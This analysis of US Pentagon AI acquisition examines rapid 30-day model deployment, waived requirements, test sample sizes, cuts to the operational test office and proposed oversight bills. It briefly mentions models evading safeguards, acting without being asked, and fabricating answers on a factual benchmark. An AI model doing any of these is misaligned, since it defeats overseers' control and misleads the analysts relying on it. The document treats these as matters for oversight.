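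American and British delays are easier to see than Chinese ones because auditors, legislators and journalists report them. The Army's abandoned 800-day review became widely known after GAO examined it, and Britain publicly missed its deadline for an investment plan. A similar delay in Beijing might never be reported. The requests that CSET studied are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check its findings.

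The Pentagon's plans for AI-Enabled Deterrence are also secret, so outsiders can judge whether they pass a threat test no better than they can judge whether China's plans do.

This secrecy can distort each side's estimate of the other. Probasco and colleagues use China's short deadlines to argue that the United States should buy technology faster. That may be good advice, but a PLA unit's request doesn't prove that the unit received what it wanted. An American planner who counted every request as a working system would set the US requirement too high. A Chinese planner would make the same mistake by assuming that Congress had approved the Pentagon's $102.5 billion request for AI and drones.

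## What is lost when requirements and tests are waived?

A requirement permits a purchase and sets the level of performance that testers measure the system against. If the system falls short, the buyer can refuse delivery or ask for a lower price. Cost analysts also need to know the required level, because comparing the prices of two products makes little sense unless both can do the job.

Hegseth's 30-day rule sets no such figure, so it tells a tester nothing about how well a model has to work.

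### One task, with and without an error limit

Suppose an intelligence office wants AI to summarize reports and requires that no more than 1 percent of the summaries contain an error that would mislead an analyst about something important.

Testers can check this by comparing a random sample of summaries with the original reports. If the model's true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no serious errors in *n* summaries is

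*(1 − p)^n*

Testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent if they check 299 summaries and find no serious errors, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which *0.99^n* is below 0.05. At 20 minutes per summary, five analysts could finish the roughly 100 hours of work in half a week.

A stricter limit takes much longer to test. For a limit of 0.1 percent, the same five analysts would have to check 2,995 summaries, which would take about five weeks. That is slightly over 30 days, while the first test fits easily within that time. The stricter limit might be sensible if officers use the summaries to choose targets, but wasteful if analysts only use them to decide what to read first.

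If the stated need is just the newest model, testers can still count errors, but they have no limit to judge the count against. Suppose they find serious errors in 3 percent of the summaries. Nobody has decided whether that is acceptable, so the model will probably go into use unless it fails a security check. The office would also have weak grounds for refusing to pay. And a new model can be worse at a particular job than the one it replaces, which the office would discover only if somebody compared them.

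The office could fix this last problem with little effort by running every new model on a fixed set of reports and switching only if the new model makes no more serious errors than the old one. This would not require predicting what AI will be able to do in two years, but someone would have to maintain the test and keep it secret so that companies could not tune their models to it.

### What does the software guidance cover?

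Program managers also need to know how to write a good test for AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the guidance for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's preferred route for software. Programs on this pathway still need a test strategy that explains how testers will check each feature and show that the software works in real operations.

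Lugo and Davis took two hypothetical programs through the pathway's planning stage. One was an AI tool that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software for planning fuel-efficient flights. Both programs followed the same rules, so a gap that appeared only for the AI tool was probably related to AI.

They then rated how well the guidance covered five needs of the AI tool.

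| Need | Coverage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Full | The advice specific to AI is mostly in supplementary documents |
| Data, and the rights to use it | Partial | No minimum standards for recording where training data came from or checking its labels |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to the data and model behind it |
| Monitoring and updates | Partial | No clear trigger for retraining a model whose performance declines |
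| Human oversight | Partial | No standard review points or criteria for decisions |

The study did not rate any need as completely uncovered. It found the guidance on data, testing and security generally adequate for the flight planner, because the software uses established data and engineers can test it with ordinary methods.

If the AI tool recommended the wrong target, these gaps might leave the program office unable to tell whether somebody had hacked the code, corrupted the training data or tampered with the model.

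The high rating for testing also depends on program managers finding the right documents. The pathway's main instructions cover ordinary software tests. Advice on judging a model whose answers vary is in separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office, and a manager who misses it may use tests that are too narrow. Lugo and Davis collected the rules in November 2025, two months before Hegseth created the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing rules that are not in statute.

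One person did all the rating, and the study covers written policy, not the results of real programs. Lugo and Davis think the study's findings may apply less to simpler office tools such as GenAI.mil.

### Who will do the testing?

Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon was right to remove many of its old barriers to AI but has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it now buys. They write that in May it approved more AI companies for its most secret networks without adding evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match.

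They also argue that a single round of testing is no longer enough. The Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and stayed the same, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly. As evidence of unreliability, they cite a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. These figures are weak evidence of how often current models would get a summary wrong, because the benchmark dates from 2025 and recalling facts is different from summarizing a report the model has been given. The wide range is more useful evidence, because it suggests a buyer cannot assume one leading model is as reliable as another.

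Kane and Chaudhry warn that rushed testing could make users trust AI too much or too little. Some will accept a fluent recommendation because it includes precise coordinates, while others will stop using a model after it fails in ways nobody warned them about. Either reaction would reduce the benefit of getting the model within 30 days.

### Cuts at the operational test office

The Pentagon has also weakened its main independent check on whether weapons work. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons. The office oversees realistic tests and reports to the Defense Secretary and Congress.

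In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut most of its staff. He said the changes would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that the law did not require, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office had 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number of positions fell to 30 in June 2025 and rose to 45 by January 2026.

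The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Part of the drop came from programs that had finished testing, merged or ended, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it. But the remaining staff told GAO they had to cover more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented flaws.

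Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, notes that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a flawed weapon reaching troops. This is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer people is less likely to find such a case.

Two changes are especially relevant to AI. The office closed its emerging technologies directorate, although it rebuilt its cyber program to nearly its former size. In February 2026, it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the fast middle-tier route. Staff worried that the military services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires for major programs. The law does not explicitly place middle-tier programs under the office, so restoring every lost job would not fully solve the problem.

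The office mainly oversees weapons, so the cuts probably matter more for AI that helps fly drones or select targets than for a chatbot that drafts emails.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By the end of July 2026, it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that an official explained the removal by saying adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. This is a reasonable concern about future reports, but some of the old ones had been public for years, so foreign governments probably have copies.

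Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They pointed out in their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) that the 2026 defense policy act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job.

### Could fewer checks raise the price?

Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025) criticized proposals in the bill that became that act. Lawmakers wanted to reduce testing requirements and the cost information that companies have to disclose. Supporters said this would improve efficiency and encourage innovation. The essay argued that the Pentagon would find it harder to negotiate a fair price or check whether a product did what the seller promised.

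This argument is strongest for software that only the military buys. A commercial model usually has competitors and other customers, so the Pentagon can often spot an inflated price without seeing the company's accounts. But the price civilian customers pay does not show whether the model is good enough for a military task. The essay was a warning about a bill, so it cannot show that prices rose afterwards.

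### The case for moving faster

Hegseth argues that slow purchasing is dangerous too. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Scanlon, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In his January AI strategy, he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment." Alignment usually means how closely an AI model's behavior matches what people intend.

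Two past cases give his view some support. Soldiers died in Iraq while a request for mine-resistant vehicles went unanswered. Pentagon testers criticized early Predator drones, but commanders who had used them wanted more.

Traditional tests are also a poor fit for AI. If a company replaces its model before a long test is over, the results describe a model the military no longer uses.

GAO warned about the staff cuts, but it also thinks the Pentagon's test policies need to change. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations for modernizing them, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven. GAO found that early involvement of testers, which could make testing faster and more useful, was among the practices largely missing. According to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had not addressed any of the recommendations by August 2026.

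Whether a test is worth the delay depends on what the model is for. Suppose testing takes *t* days, each day of delay costs *v*, and the test has a probability *p* of preventing damage worth *D*. Waiting is worthwhile if

*p × D > v × t*

Suppose a tool is worth $100,000 a day. Delaying its use for a 30-day test costs $3 million. If the test has a 1 percent chance of preventing $50 million in damage, its expected benefit is $500,000, so the military should not wait. If the potential damage is $1 billion, the expected benefit rises to $10 million and the test is well worth the delay.

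Hegseth's claim is therefore plausible for much office work, where mistakes are usually easy to correct. It is harder to defend for targeting, although delay can also do great harm during a war. A military can reduce the harm from delay by giving a new model to a small group of users while testing continues.

### Attempts to restore the checks

In Memorandum 11, Trump ordered an AI testing range and made assurance, the work of ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, one of the memorandum's four pillars. But Kane and Chaudhry note that he did not say which office was responsible for assurance or direct any money to it.

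In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed new reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes what these companies would have to do:

- disclose their security measures, who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and past cases of a model evading safeguards or acting without being asked
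- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours
- report serious flaws or worrying behavior within seven days of finding that they are material
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate

The Pentagon could learn about failures outside the military, but it would depend on companies to report their own problems. Those reports would also not show whether a model summarizes intelligence accurately enough.

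A May subcommittee draft of the annual defense policy bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would write the 30-day target for new models into law as an objective. It would also require security tests, including simulated attacks on the models, and keep existing test rules in force. The Pentagon's AI office would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate and deploy models, which would help show where the delays are.

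Another provision would create a program for reporting AI incidents, including near misses that could have caused significant harm. In the most serious cases, officials would have to confirm that corrective measures were in place before operational use of the system continued. A third would make the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons and on AI that materially influences decisions about using force, presumably including targeting tools such as Maven.

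The 30-day provision focuses on security testing, so program offices would still have to decide how accurate a model needs to be for each job. The summarizing model could withstand every simulated attack and still make too many mistakes.

None of these provisions is law yet, and lawmakers could still change or drop them. The House passed its version of the policy bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, but a Senate vote to take up its committee's version failed, according to POGO, a group that monitors government. The two versions were still separate in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared them. In early December, Senate leaders were considering combining the policy bill with another stopgap spending bill.
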